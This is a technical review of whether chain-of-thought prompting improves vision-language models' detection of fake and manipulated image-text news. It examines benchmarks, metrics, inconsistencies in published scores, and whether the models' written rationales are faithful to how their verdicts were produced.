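# Chain-of-thought prompting for fake-news and manipulation classification: accuracy gains and the faithfulness of the reasoning

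## Judging a news item step by step: the tasks, the prompts and the measures

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives its final answer. It became popular in 2022, mostly on arithmetic and logic problems. Researchers have since tried it on fake news, including the common form that pairs a picture with a line or two of text. Vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text as input, handle such items; many papers call them LVLMs or MLLMs. Two questions about CoT prompting need separate answers. One is whether writing out the reasoning makes a VLM's verdict right more often. The other is whether the reasoning, which people naturally read as the explanation of the verdict, reflects what produced it.

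### Three judgements about a picture and its caption

An image-text item can mislead in several ways. *MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the checking into three tasks and contains about 35,000 items.

Manipulation classification means deciding whether someone has altered the image or the text of a news item. In one item, captioned as Hillary Clinton speaking at a town hall meeting in Las Vegas, the photograph was altered to show her under an open sky instead of indoors. Changes to the text also count, such as changing Justin Trudeau's location in a caption from Saint John, New Brunswick, to the Tower of London.

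Out-of-context classification covers genuine images paired with text that does not belong to them. The benchmark's example pairs a photograph of a Muslim protest with a caption about a girl holding a sign in support of Trump. Nobody has edited the image or the text, so there are no traces of tampering to find.

Veracity classification means deciding whether a claim is true, with an image as evidence. One claim is that elephants find humans cute in the way humans find puppies cute. The correct label is "supported" when the image shows an elephant and a person getting on well. With a photograph of plants it is "refuted", even though Wang and colleagues write that such a picture makes the claim impossible to check. "Refuted" in this dataset therefore includes claims that the image does not help to check.

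The tasks are less distinct than their names suggest. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts 11,000 items by whether the falsehood is in the text, the image or the pairing of the two. *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, 2026) describes an item with the caption "Black Canary is real". The VLM recognised Black Canary as a fictional character but labelled the item a mismatch between picture and text, and only on reflection changed the label to false text. Both answers would have been marked correct in a test with only "real" and "fake" as labels. *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey by Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), adds manipulative intent, where accurate material is arranged to steer the reader. In MFC-Bench, only the items in which a neutral caption has been made dramatic come close to this.

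### What a VLM does with the item

An image encoder first turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors. These go into the language model together with the caption and the question. The model then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. For an item $x$ and a rationale $r$ made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_L$:

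$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The model generates the verdict $y$ as tokens in the same sequence as the rationale $r$. It draws the verdict from $P(y \mid x, r)$ if the rationale comes first, and from $P(y \mid x)$ if the verdict comes first, in which case nothing it writes afterwards can affect the verdict.

The simplest set-up asks for no rationale. Wang and colleagues describe the task, ask for instance "Does this claim match its image?", and end with "Answer yes or no." Tan lists the typical mistakes under such direct prompting. The model treats a claim as true because the picture looks realistic, mistakes a loose connection in topic for a real match, or concludes that the image was edited when it merely lacks evidence.

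### Five arrangements that all go by the name of reasoning

Zero-shot CoT adds an instruction to the prompt but no examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the wording "Let's think step by step". Its method first prompts the model for reasoning, then prompts it again with the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy did not improve on common-sense questions, which are arguably closer to judging a news caption. Wang and colleagues used the same instruction in MFC-Bench, with mixed results, but they kept "Answer yes or no." at the end of the prompt. This makes theirs a weak test of written steps, because a model that follows the last line may write no reasoning.

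*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced few-shot CoT, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. The model is supposed to apply the same pattern to the next item. In MFC-Bench, the solved example is the Clinton item, and the reasoning given is that a town hall meeting does not fit a background of sky and clouds.

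Other prompts split the task into fixed checks. MMD-Agent, which Liu and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark, has the VLM check whether the text is true, then whether the image is true, then whether the two are consistent, and it can look things up in Wikipedia. Because this procedure changes several things at once, its gains are hard to attribute. Tan got a macro-F1 (explained below) of 45.2 with a simple prompt, 57.3 with MMD-Agent, and 63.4 with a direct prompt that had clearer instructions and label definitions. At least some of the apparent benefit of reasoning in stages could come from telling the model what the labels mean.

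A developer can also train the model to reason before it answers. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* The model writes several responses to the same image, and training makes it favour those that receive more reward than the rest of the group. A response is rewarded for putting the reasoning before the answer, as the format requires, and for reaching the right verdict. For an edited image, the second reward depends on how well the box the model draws overlaps the edited area. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is true. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026) presents REFORM, a detector whose training is meant to make the reasoning logically consistent with the verdict, though a rationale can agree with a verdict without having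 caused it.

The last category is explanations written after the verdict. In *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (Guo, Cui and Hong, 2026), a separately trained image model decides whether the picture is forged and marks the region. A VLM then receives that marked region and writes the explanation. Wang and colleagues also call the justifications they collected for MFC-Bench post-hoc, but they obtained them by dropping the "Answer yes or no" line from the prompt, so a model could write its reasons before its verdict.

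The text can influence the verdict in the first four arrangements, provided the model really writes it first, but not in the fifth. Wei and colleagues found that when the reasoning came after the answer on mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at about the level without reasoning. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) give more direct evidence in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. They planted one false sentence about the picture at the start of a VLM's reasoning, and tested ten models on general vision tasks, not news. On photographs of everyday scenes, counting only questions that a model otherwise got right, accuracy was 94% after a neutral sentence and 50% after the false one, even though the models had the image throughout.

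The reasoning a model writes can steer its verdict, but it may not have done so in a given case. The verdict "fake" may in effect be fixed before the model generates any reasoning.

### Scores, and a detector that always answers "fake"

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly. The other measures belong to one class at a time. For the class "fake", precision is the share of items called fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of the fake items that the model caught. F1 combines the two:

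$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, each with equal weight.

In MMFakeBench, 30% of the items are real, so a detector that answers "fake" every time has an accuracy of 70%. Its precision on fakes is 70% and its recall is 100%, which gives a fake-class F1 of 82.4%. It never finds a real item, so its real-class F1 is 0% and its macro-F1 is 41.2%. A detector that ignores the content of every item can therefore report a respectable accuracy and a high F1 if the type of F1 isn't specified.

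The veracity part of MFC-Bench is even more lopsided, with 1,531 of its 2,000 items labelled "refuted". Always answering "refuted" would score 76.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 43.4. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the open models that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 78.4% and 51.3, so its accuracy alone would make it look much better than it is. The number of labels matters too. MMFakeBench has four, and a detector that always gives one of the most common labels gets a macro-F1 of only about 11.5, so a score of 57 there is not comparable to a 57 on a two-way test.

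Gains can be reported in percentage points or relative to the starting score. Tan's improvement from 45.2 to 63.4 is 18.2 percentage points, or 40% of the starting score. Both figures are legitimate, but only the first measures the change on the score's own scale. The 7.6% gain reported for the M-DRUM experiment with human-written step-by-step examples is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of gain it is and what the starting score was.

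### Correct, plausible, faithful

None of these scores measures the quality of the rationale. A rationale is factually correct if what it states about the item and the world is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two further properties. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on vision-language explanations, also warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the correct argument for the task.

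An invented item shows how much the three can differ. A photograph of a collapsed bridge circulates with the caption "BRIDGE AT HOLLEN COLLAPSES IN MONDAY'S STORM". The photograph is unedited, but it was taken years earlier and shows a different bridge. A VLM correctly answers "fake". Suppose the verdict changes to "real" when someone retypes the caption in ordinary letters, and no other change to the item has any effect, so the capitals produced the verdict. The model might have given any of these three rationales.

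| Rationale | Factually correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hollen does not have lamp posts like the ones in the photograph." | Yes | No, it sounds like a quibble | No |
| "The shadows under the broken span point the wrong way, so someone has edited the picture." | No, the shadows are fine | Yes | No |
| "The caption is in capitals, and newspapers never print true captions in capitals." | No, some do | No | Yes |

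All three come with the same correct verdict, so accuracy cannot tell them apart. Asking a panel of readers would not help either, because they would pick the shadows. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because these measure plausibility. In MFC-Bench, people and GPT-4 scored justifications for informativeness, soundness, readability and how misleading they were, and these ratings also measure plausibility.

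More recent definitions specify what "reflects" means. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a correct causal account of the computation, which may be simplified but not misleading. Its steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its negation could change the outcome. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They are inconsistent about soundness, however. They call it "not a strict requirement" because a model may itself reason badly, but then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. If soundness is necessary, the capitals rationale does not count as faithful. It does under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and that result seems more useful for anyone trying to find out what a detector responds to.

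Ai and colleagues write the requirement as a pair of inequalities. The rationale $R$ must raise the probability of the verdict by at least some amount $\epsilon$, and the probability that the model actually used $R$ must be at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small:

$$P(y \mid x, R) - P(y \mid x) \ge \epsilon, \qquad P(R \text{ is used}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Researchers can estimate the left-hand condition by running the model with and without the rationale. The right-hand condition states the goal but not how to measure it, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

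### Why written steps might help, and why they might not

Reasoning step by step may help a model check a caption, which often takes background knowledge (who held an office, what a city looks like). Text-only experiments indicate that models recall more of what they have stored when they reason first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that writing down related facts accounts for much of the benefit, and that inventing facts along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely.

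They also found something awkward for anyone who would read faithfulness off an accuracy gain. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, but part of the gain evidently comes from the extra computation and owes nothing to what the words say. (Wei and colleagues had seen no such benefit from rows of dots in 2022, with older models and mathematics problems.)

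Written steps could also help with comparing image and text. Once the model has described the picture, it can compare text with text, which VLMs seem to do better than checking text against an image. Lyu and colleagues found that models overcame a planted false sentence in 86% of cases when a written description replaced the photograph. But the description has to be right, and when the same models were shown the photograph, they still went along with the false sentence in 46% of cases.

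Written reasoning steps look least promising for detecting manipulated images. If the image encoder has not passed on the traces of an edit, the model cannot recover them by describing the image. Guo and colleagues used CLIP, an image encoder common in VLMs, to compare the original and forged versions of two pictures. The features were 96.3% similar when a cat had been replaced and 98.5% similar when a person had been added. Two pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, and a model trained to look for small differences may still detect them. The VLM that Udayanga and colleagues trained on edited images detected edits more accurately than the four specialised detectors they compared it with. But *ForgeryVCR* (2026) agrees with Guo and colleagues that current VLMs pick up the meaning of a scene and miss low-level traces of editing. It gives the model forensic tools that make those traces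 visible for use in its reasoning.

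## Step-by-step examples written by people: the M-DRUM experiment

The 2024 study that introduced M-DRUM, a VLM trained to detect manipulated news and explain the manipulation, included an early test of few-shot CoT on image-text news. Adding reasoning steps written by people to the prompt reportedly raised accuracy by 7.6% and F1 by 5.0%.

### The benchmark and the detector

The developers also built the benchmark, HFFN (Human-centric and Fact-related Fake News). Its 655 items each pair a news picture with a headline, and they cover entertainment, sport, politics and a mixed fourth category. Of these items, 68.4% are manipulated. There are five types of manipulation, of which three affect only the picture or only the text and two involve both. Annotators wrote a summary of each item and a "clue revelation", which points out the signs that the item is real or fake. These two texts became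 the reasoning steps in the CoT experiment.

A detector that always answers "fake" would score 68.4% accuracy on HFFN, with a fake-class F1 of 81.2%.

M-DRUM encodes the item with ImageBind, an existing encoder for several media, and with a second encoder that handles only faces. A small trained component, the prediction head, uses the combined features to estimate whether the item is fake and where it was altered. M-DRUM converts this estimate into vectors and adds them to the prompt of Vicuna-7B, the language model that writes the answer. The prompt therefore already contains something like another detector's output when Vicuna starts writing.

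The developers first trained the face encoder and the prompt-building components to classify items from DGM4, a large collection of manipulated news. They then trained the prompt-building components further on HFFN, to reproduce the human-written reasoning. Because the model has already trained on HFFN, "zero-shot" here means only that the prompt contains no solved examples. If the developers kept training and test items apart, they tested on fewer than 655 items, but they do not say how many.

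Without examples in the prompt, M-DRUM reached 80.4% accuracy. Two earlier detectors, HAMMER and MCAN, reached 72.2% and 71.0%, not much better than always answering "fake".

### One example hurts, four help

The developers then added solved examples without reasoning steps. The last column below shows how many items M-DRUM classified as fake for every 100 that were actually fake, calculated as recall divided by precision.

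| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Called fake per 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 93.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 89 |
| One | 39.6% | 64.7% | 25.3% | 36.4% | 39 |
| Two | 59.6% | 81.0% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 76 |
| Four | 86.3% | 88.5% | 96.8% | 92.5% | 109 |

The developers suggest that a few examples confuse the model, while a larger number lets it infer the implicit rules. That is possible, but much of the change down the table is in how readily M-DRUM labels items "fake". With four examples it caught more of the fakes, but a larger share of its "fake" labels were wrong.

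*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found a similar drop in GPT-3, a text-only model, whose accuracy often fell when it went from no examples to one because it kept repeating that example's label. If M-DRUM's single example was a genuine item, the same bias would explain why it missed three quarters of the fakes. But this bias can't explain the whole drop. If the one-example row is correct, M-DRUM labelled 25% of the manipulated items and about 30% of the genuine ones as fake, so it had lost the ability to tell them apart as well as leaning towards "real".

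Evidence from text-only tests on how examples affect misinformation detection is mixed too. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, a 2026 test on financial misinformation, smaller models got worse with more examples, while larger ones improved. GPT-5 Mini rose from 45.2% without examples to 57.5% with eight. M-DRUM uses a small language model but did best with four examples, so it fits neither pattern neatly.

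### What the 7.6% was added to

For the CoT run, the developers added the human-written summary and clues to the examples. The fair comparison is with the same examples without those texts. The description of the result does not say whether the developers made that comparison or measured the gain from some other row of the table. Nor does it say whether 7.6% means percentage points or a share of the starting score. The possibilities are far apart:

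| Starting point | Accuracy before | After a gain of 7.6 points | After a relative gain of 7.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80.4% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| One example | 39.6% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| Two examples | 59.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Four examples | 86.3% | 93.9% | 92.9% |

The gain from CoT is probably in percentage points. The developers write that M-DRUM beats the earlier detectors by 8.2% and that four examples beat none by 5.9%, and both figures are differences in points. The natural baseline would be the four-example setting, which performed best, and adding the gain to it would put M-DRUM with CoT at 93.9%.

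But if the CoT prompt had four examples and the developers compared it with the prompt that had none, the result would be 88.0%, only 1.7 points above four plain examples. If the gain was also relative, the result would be 86.5%, and the human-written steps would have added 0.2 points. If the starting point was one or two examples, M-DRUM did worse with CoT than with no examples.

A more serious doubt is whether M-DRUM's prompt included the annotators' summary and clues for the item being tested. The developers write that it reasoned "based on both original news content and manually annotated intermediate steps", which may refer only to the steps in the solved examples or also to those for the tested item. Including the latter would have leaked the answer, because a clue such as "the face shows signs of editing" is almost the verdict itself. The developers also speak of "generating" the chain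 of thought along with the answer, which suggests that M-DRUM wrote its own steps and makes a leak less likely, though still possible.

Even without a leak, M-DRUM's written steps could not have affected its verdict in the CoT run if they came after it. The sample outputs that the developers print follow that order, with the verdict first ("No, the news is fake") and the reasons afterwards. The steps in the examples could still have helped by showing the model what counts as a sign of manipulation, much as clearer label definitions helped in Tan's comparison. In that case, the model would have benefited from reading human reasoning rather than from writing its own.

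### How much could be chance

A score on a limited number of items is an estimate of how the model would do on all items of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If M-DRUM's 80.4% comes from a test on all 655 items, the standard error is 1.55 points and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors to either side) is about ±3 points. Developers often test on only a fifth of their data, which here would be 131 items. The interval would then be about ±7 points, roughly the size of the reported CoT gain.

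The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both contain error. If the scores are independent, their standard errors combine as $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$. A rise from 80.4% to 88.0% then has an interval of ±3.9 points on 655 items and ±8.8 on 131, so the smaller test could not distinguish the 7.6-point gain from no gain. Starting from 86.3%, the intervals are ±3.2 and ±7.2, and the interval around the gain would narrowly exclude zero even in the smaller test.

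Miller recommends a paired analysis when two set-ups classify the same items. This analysis uses the difference between the set-ups on each item, and it usually gives a narrower confidence interval because both set-ups tend to make errors on the same items. Applying it here would require M-DRUM's item-by-item verdicts.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of examples. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film-review examples and changed only their order, and accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. M-DRUM is a different model on a different task, so it may be much less sensitive. Still, one set of four examples in one order is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning steps.

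### Scores that do not fit one test set

The few-shot table has a further problem. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the tested items were fake, provided that they come from pooled counts on one test set and every item received a verdict. Let $\pi$ be the share of fakes, $A$ accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall. Missed fakes make up a share $\pi(1-R)$ of all items, and false alarms make up $\pi R(1/P-1)$. Together these are all the errors, $1-A$, so

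$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

All four rows should give the same share, but they give about 87% with no examples, 68% with one, 76% with two and 87% with four. Rounding in the published figures changes each result by less than a percentage point.

The same check fails on the ablations, in which the developers retrained M-DRUM without one type of input. The implied shares are 81% without the picture, 69% without the text and 84% without the face features. So the problem probably lies in how the developers scored or reported the results in general, not in something specific to the example prompts.

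One possible cause is that different runs used different items. This would matter because on a test set with 87% fakes, always answering "fake" would score 87%, slightly more than M-DRUM's best few-shot result.

A more harmless cause would be answers that gave no usable verdict. If the true share is HFFN's 68.4%, the one-example row already fits, and the other three fit if some genuine items, between 3% and 4% of the test set, counted as errors in accuracy but not as false alarms. The developers mention that PandaGPT, the model whose parameters M-DRUM started from, sometimes failed to produce coherent words. If missing verdicts are the cause, the comparisons between rows would largely stand. Misprints are also possible.

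The accuracy figures are inconsistent, so they can't all be scores from one set of items, all answered and all counted the same way, as they appear to be. CoT may still have helped, and four examples may still have been better than none.

It also complicates the most natural reading of the CoT result, that the gain was measured from the four-example scores. Adding 7.6 points of accuracy and 5.0 of F1 to those scores gives 93.9% accuracy and 97.5% F1. But if counts are pooled and every item gets a verdict, F1 cannot exceed 96.9% at 93.9% accuracy. Either the gain was measured from another row, or the CoT scores have the same defect as the table.

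### What the raters scored

The developers also had twelve people rate the explanations. Each rater scored five randomly chosen items from 1 to 10 on exactness, certainty and detail. Exactness meant that the reasoning was correct and consistent with the news content. Certainty meant that it was clear, with low scores for ambiguous answers, and detail meant that it went beyond generalities.

| Source of the explanation | Exactness | Certainty | Detail |
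|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 9.30 | 8.97 | 8.48 |
| M-DRUM | 9.10 | 8.45 | 7.25 |
| LLaVA | 2.03 | 7.17 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4 | 2.33 | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| PandaGPT | 1.42 | 4.65 | 1.82 |

M-DRUM comes close to the human annotators, but unlike the other three models, it had been trained to reproduce explanations of this kind. The scale also marks down cautious answers. One HFFN item is a digitally altered photograph of a man waving, with the caption "He opened a new era of idols in Chinese sports." GPT-4 answered that it could not verify the item from an image alone and suggested consulting credible sources. A fact-checker might say the same, but the scale counts this answer as ambiguous. M-DRUM called the item fake and pointed to the man's "very unnatural smile".

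Exactness is mainly a measure of factual correctness, while certainty and detail are closer to plausibility. None of the three tests whether the smile had anything to do with the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg give a simple reason why raters could not have judged this: people who already understood how the model decides would not need the explanation. They also use almost this situation as an example. When a text generator learns from human-written explanations, its output will tend to be plausible, with no guarantee of faithfulness. (Later detectors, such as *CORE*, which learns to reason about conflicts within a news item, also train on explanations.)

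M-DRUM gives a specific reason to doubt that the smile led to the verdict, because its prediction head passes its own estimate to Vicuna. The verdict "fake" may come largely from that estimate, with the smile added afterwards because annotators often wrote about faces. The ablations are weak evidence against this. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.5% without the face features, so faces do seem to matter to M-DRUM in general. But this compares two separately trained models over a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the man's smile affected this verdict. A closer test would have been to restore the original face in that photograph, change nothing else, and see whether the verdict changed.

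## The same model with and without the instruction to reason

The most direct way to test whether reasoning improves a VLM's verdicts is to change only the prompt. The model, news items and scoring stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the prompt. Comparing two detectors or two training runs leaves many more possible explanations for a difference. A prompt comparison also gives both scores, whereas M-DRUM's reported gain is hard to interpret partly because readers can't tell what baseline it was measured against.

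What such a comparison measures is the effect of the instruction, though, and a model told to reason may not do so. Suppose the instruction leads the model to write reasoning it would otherwise have skipped on a share $c$ of the items, and that accuracy on those items changes by $\delta$ on average. If the instruction has no other effect, the overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = c\,\delta$$

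A model told to reason may not do so on every item, just as some patients in a drug trial don't take their pills. If it reasons on only a tenth of the items, a gain of 10 points on those items becomes a gain of 1 point overall. The instruction can also have other effects, such as changing the format of the answer and how reliably a scoring program finds the verdict in it.

### Seven models on MFC-Bench

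Wang and colleagues used zero-shot, zero-shot CoT, few-shot and few-shot CoT prompts on MFC-Bench. Manipulation classification accounts for 31,000 of the benchmark's items, and the other two tasks have 2,000 each. Five of the seven kinds of manipulation affect the picture (swapped faces, altered expressions, new backgrounds, AI-generated replacements and Photoshop edits), and two affect the caption (a changed place or time, and a changed tone).

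They tested 18 models with the plain zero-shot prompt and seven of these also with zero-shot CoT, which adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The table gives macro-F1 without and with that sentence.

| Model | Manipulation | Out-of-context | Veracity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4 → 59.6 | 84.8 → 65.0 | 63.0 → 51.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 56.5 → 55.1 | 57.2 → 39.1 | 51.3 → 46.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 30.5 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 47.6 | 49.3 → 36.9 |
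| LLaVA-OneVision | 55.5 → 58.3 | 75.4 → 72.7 | 60.3 → 61.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 45.4 → 45.2 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 69.3 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 46.6 → 47.0 | 80.1 → 79.8 | 75.5 → 77.1 |
| Yi-VL | 43.8 → 42.5 | 70.4 → 69.3 | 60.0 → 56.1 |
| Mean change | 0.0 | −6.3 | −4.8 |

On average, the instruction to reason made no difference to manipulation classification and worsened performance on the other two tasks. GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT account for most of the drop in the out-of-context average; the other five models fell by 1.3 points on average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 67.6% on 2,000 items. The 95% interval around a drop like this is about ±2.6 points, so chance does not explain it.

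The models showed little ability to detect manipulation. On altered facial expressions, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 42.9 with the plain prompt, slightly above the 40.0 that always answering "not manipulated" would score. Three professional fact-checkers, who judged 100 items of each kind and took a vote, scored 70.9 on these items. On out-of-context items they scored 73.5, below GPT-4o with the plain prompt but above GPT-4o with the CoT prompt.

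The out-of-context scores also contain some information about how the verdicts changed. Half of these items are matched and half mismatched. With equal classes and a verdict on every item, accuracy $A$ and macro-F1 $F$ determine the gap $g$ between the shares of the two classes that the model gets right:

$$g = 2\sqrt{\frac{A-F}{1-F}}$$

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy and macro-F1 are equal, so its errors fell about evenly on both classes. With CoT, it got about 95% of one class right and only 40% of the other. LLaVA-NeXT got 99% and 6% right, so it gave the same answer to about 97% of the items. Both models moved heavily towards one answer, whereas more random answers would have produced errors in both classes. Accuracy and macro-F1 don't show which class had more errors.

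### Did the models write any reasoning?

The CoT prompt asks for reasoning but ends with a conflicting instruction, "Answer yes or no." For a model that obeyed this closing instruction, $c$ is close to zero. The results of five of the seven models are compatible with this, since their out-of-context accuracy changed by 2.5 points or less.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a test of multimodal reasoning on general tasks, avoids the conflict in its prompt for yes-or-no questions about images. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags and its final answer in a box. The matching direct prompt asks for only the boxed answer. A scoring program can then find the verdict, and a researcher can check whether the model reasoned.

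GPT-4o's large fall needs some other explanation. It may have reasoned, but badly, or the scoring may have mishandled longer answers. For instance, counting every answer without a clear "yes" as a "no" would produce the same lopsided pattern. A later result gives some support to a fault in the set-up. MFC-Bench takes its out-of-context items from NewsCLIPpings, and *XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on another sample from that dataset, with a CoT prompt and no outside evidence. GPT-4o reached 80.7%, much closer to MFC-Bench's 84.8% without CoT than to its 67.6% with it. This is only weak evidence, because the samples and prompts differ.

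In the few-shot runs, Wang and colleagues used rationales written by hand to show the models how to reason. They tested GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which accept several images at once. Adding rationales to the examples made GPT-4o worse throughout and did not improve Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-OneVision improved slightly at most on manipulation and got somewhat worse on veracity. Even without rationales, the examples led Qwen2-VL to answer "no" to most items. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models handle several images poorly and that long rationales distract them from the task.

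LLaVA-NeXT, also tested with examples in the prompt, sometimes produced gibberish. When the examples included rationales, it copied one of those rationales instead of writing its own. One output described an unnatural blend of faces, "particularly noticeable in the features of the man and the child", which came word for word from an example in the prompt. A reader who saw only the output might well find it convincing.

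Wang and colleagues dropped "Answer yes or no." from the prompt only when generating the justifications that people and GPT-4 rated. The table gives the human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. A high score for "misleading" means that the explanation did not fit the item's true label.

| Model | Informative | Sound | Readable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.02 | 3.71 | 4.46 | 3.56 |
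| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 3.50 | 3.77 | 4.63 | 3.68 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 2.22 | 2.45 | 3.22 | 3.36 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 2.21 | 2.54 | 3.51 | 3.32 |
| Qwen-VL | 2.63 | 3.11 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| Yi-VL | 2.34 | 3.56 | 4.50 | 3.30 |

People rated the larger LLaVA-NeXT's explanations the most informative, sound and readable of the six, but also the most misleading. InstructBLIP often answered only "yes" or "no" even without the prompt line asking for such an answer, so a better CoT prompt might not have changed its results in the main table.

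GPT-4V's explanation of one altered photograph shows how plausible reasoning can accompany a wrong answer. Someone had replaced Joe Biden's face with another man's, and the caption said that Biden was looking on as President Obama spoke. GPT-4V checked the people, the caption, the lighting and shadows, and the historical background. It wrote that the second man resembled Biden and concluded that nothing suggested manipulation. Each step sounds sensible, but GPT-4V failed the check that would have exposed the swap, possibly because the caption had already named the man as Biden.

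The ratings should be treated with some caution. GPT-4's rating prompt included the true label and the model's output but not the picture or caption, so its soundness scores can't reflect whether the explanation fitted the item. For out-of-context items, 13 of the 24 average human ratings match GPT-4's to two decimal places. Independent raters are very unlikely to agree that often, so some of the figures are probably copying errors.

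### Two earlier comparisons

Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, tested the same four types of prompt with GPT-3.5 on text-only news. Without examples, CoT raised macro-F1 on English celebrity news from 56.8 to 66.6 but hardly changed it on Chinese social media posts (67.6 to 67.7). With four examples, CoT raised the English score from 69.7 to 70.2 and lowered the Chinese score from 72.5 to 68.1. The only large gain came where the plain prompt did worst, and adding four examples without reasoning raised that score more, to 69.7. BERT, a much smaller language model that Hu and colleagues trained on the task, beat every prompt, with 76.5 in English and 75.3 in Chinese. CoT also hurt a newer small model, Qwen3-4B (2025), lowering its average score from 66.3 to 62.3 in the text-only tests reported in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026).

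For images with text, *LEMMA* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison than MFC-Bench. Its direct prompt asks for the verdict and then the reasons. Its CoT prompt adds "Let's think step by step" and asks for the reasons first, so that they can affect the verdict.

Instructing GPT-4V to reason first lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 67.8% on posts from Twitter and raised it from 73.4% to 75.4% on posts from Fakeddit, a collection from Reddit. On both datasets, it labeled fewer posts as fake when it reasoned first. The share of fakes it detected fell from 67.0% to 48.5% on Twitter and from 72.3% to 51.3% on Fakeddit, but it also mislabeled fewer genuine posts as fake. The net effect on accuracy depends partly on how many of the posts are fake, and the published scores imply about 57% on Twitter and 43% on Fakeddit. If Fakeddit had the same proportion of fakes as Twitter,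 the shift there would have lowered accuracy by between 3 and 4 points instead of raising it by 2.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the shift to a lack of evidence. One post claimed that a photograph showed the Bataclan theatre in Paris just before the 2015 attacks. When GPT-4V was asked to give its verdict first, it answered "fake" and explained that the photograph might be unrelated to the attacks. When it reasoned first, it said that it could not confirm the timing but saw nothing that contradicted the claim, and answered "real". Both explanations are reasonable responses to the same missing evidence. The results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP were mostly worse, and the mean change over the three VLMs and two datasets was −5.7 points. LEMMA, which searches the web before giving a second verdict, reached 82.4% and 82.8% with GPT-4V.

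### Four ways of reasoning from the same evidence

If missing facts are the obstacle, reasoning might help more once the model has evidence to reason from. XFacta makes it possible to test this on 1,200 real and 1,200 fake posts from X, which Xiao and colleagues collected from January 2024 to April 2025. The real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. BBC journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged the fake ones, and the researchers then checked them by hand. They matched the two groups by topic and image appearance so that a model could not succeed just by associating war with fake posts.

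Recent posts matter because a VLM may have memorized older ones. Without outside evidence, GPT-4o correctly classified 91.9% of the items in an older fact-checking collection but only 70.5% of those in XFacta.

In the reasoning test, every model received the results of two web searches, one for pages about the caption and one for pages containing the picture. Xiao and colleagues then compared four strategies:

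- CoT, in which the model gives a rationale as well as a label.
- Prompt ensembles, in which the model answers several differently worded prompts and then combines its answers.
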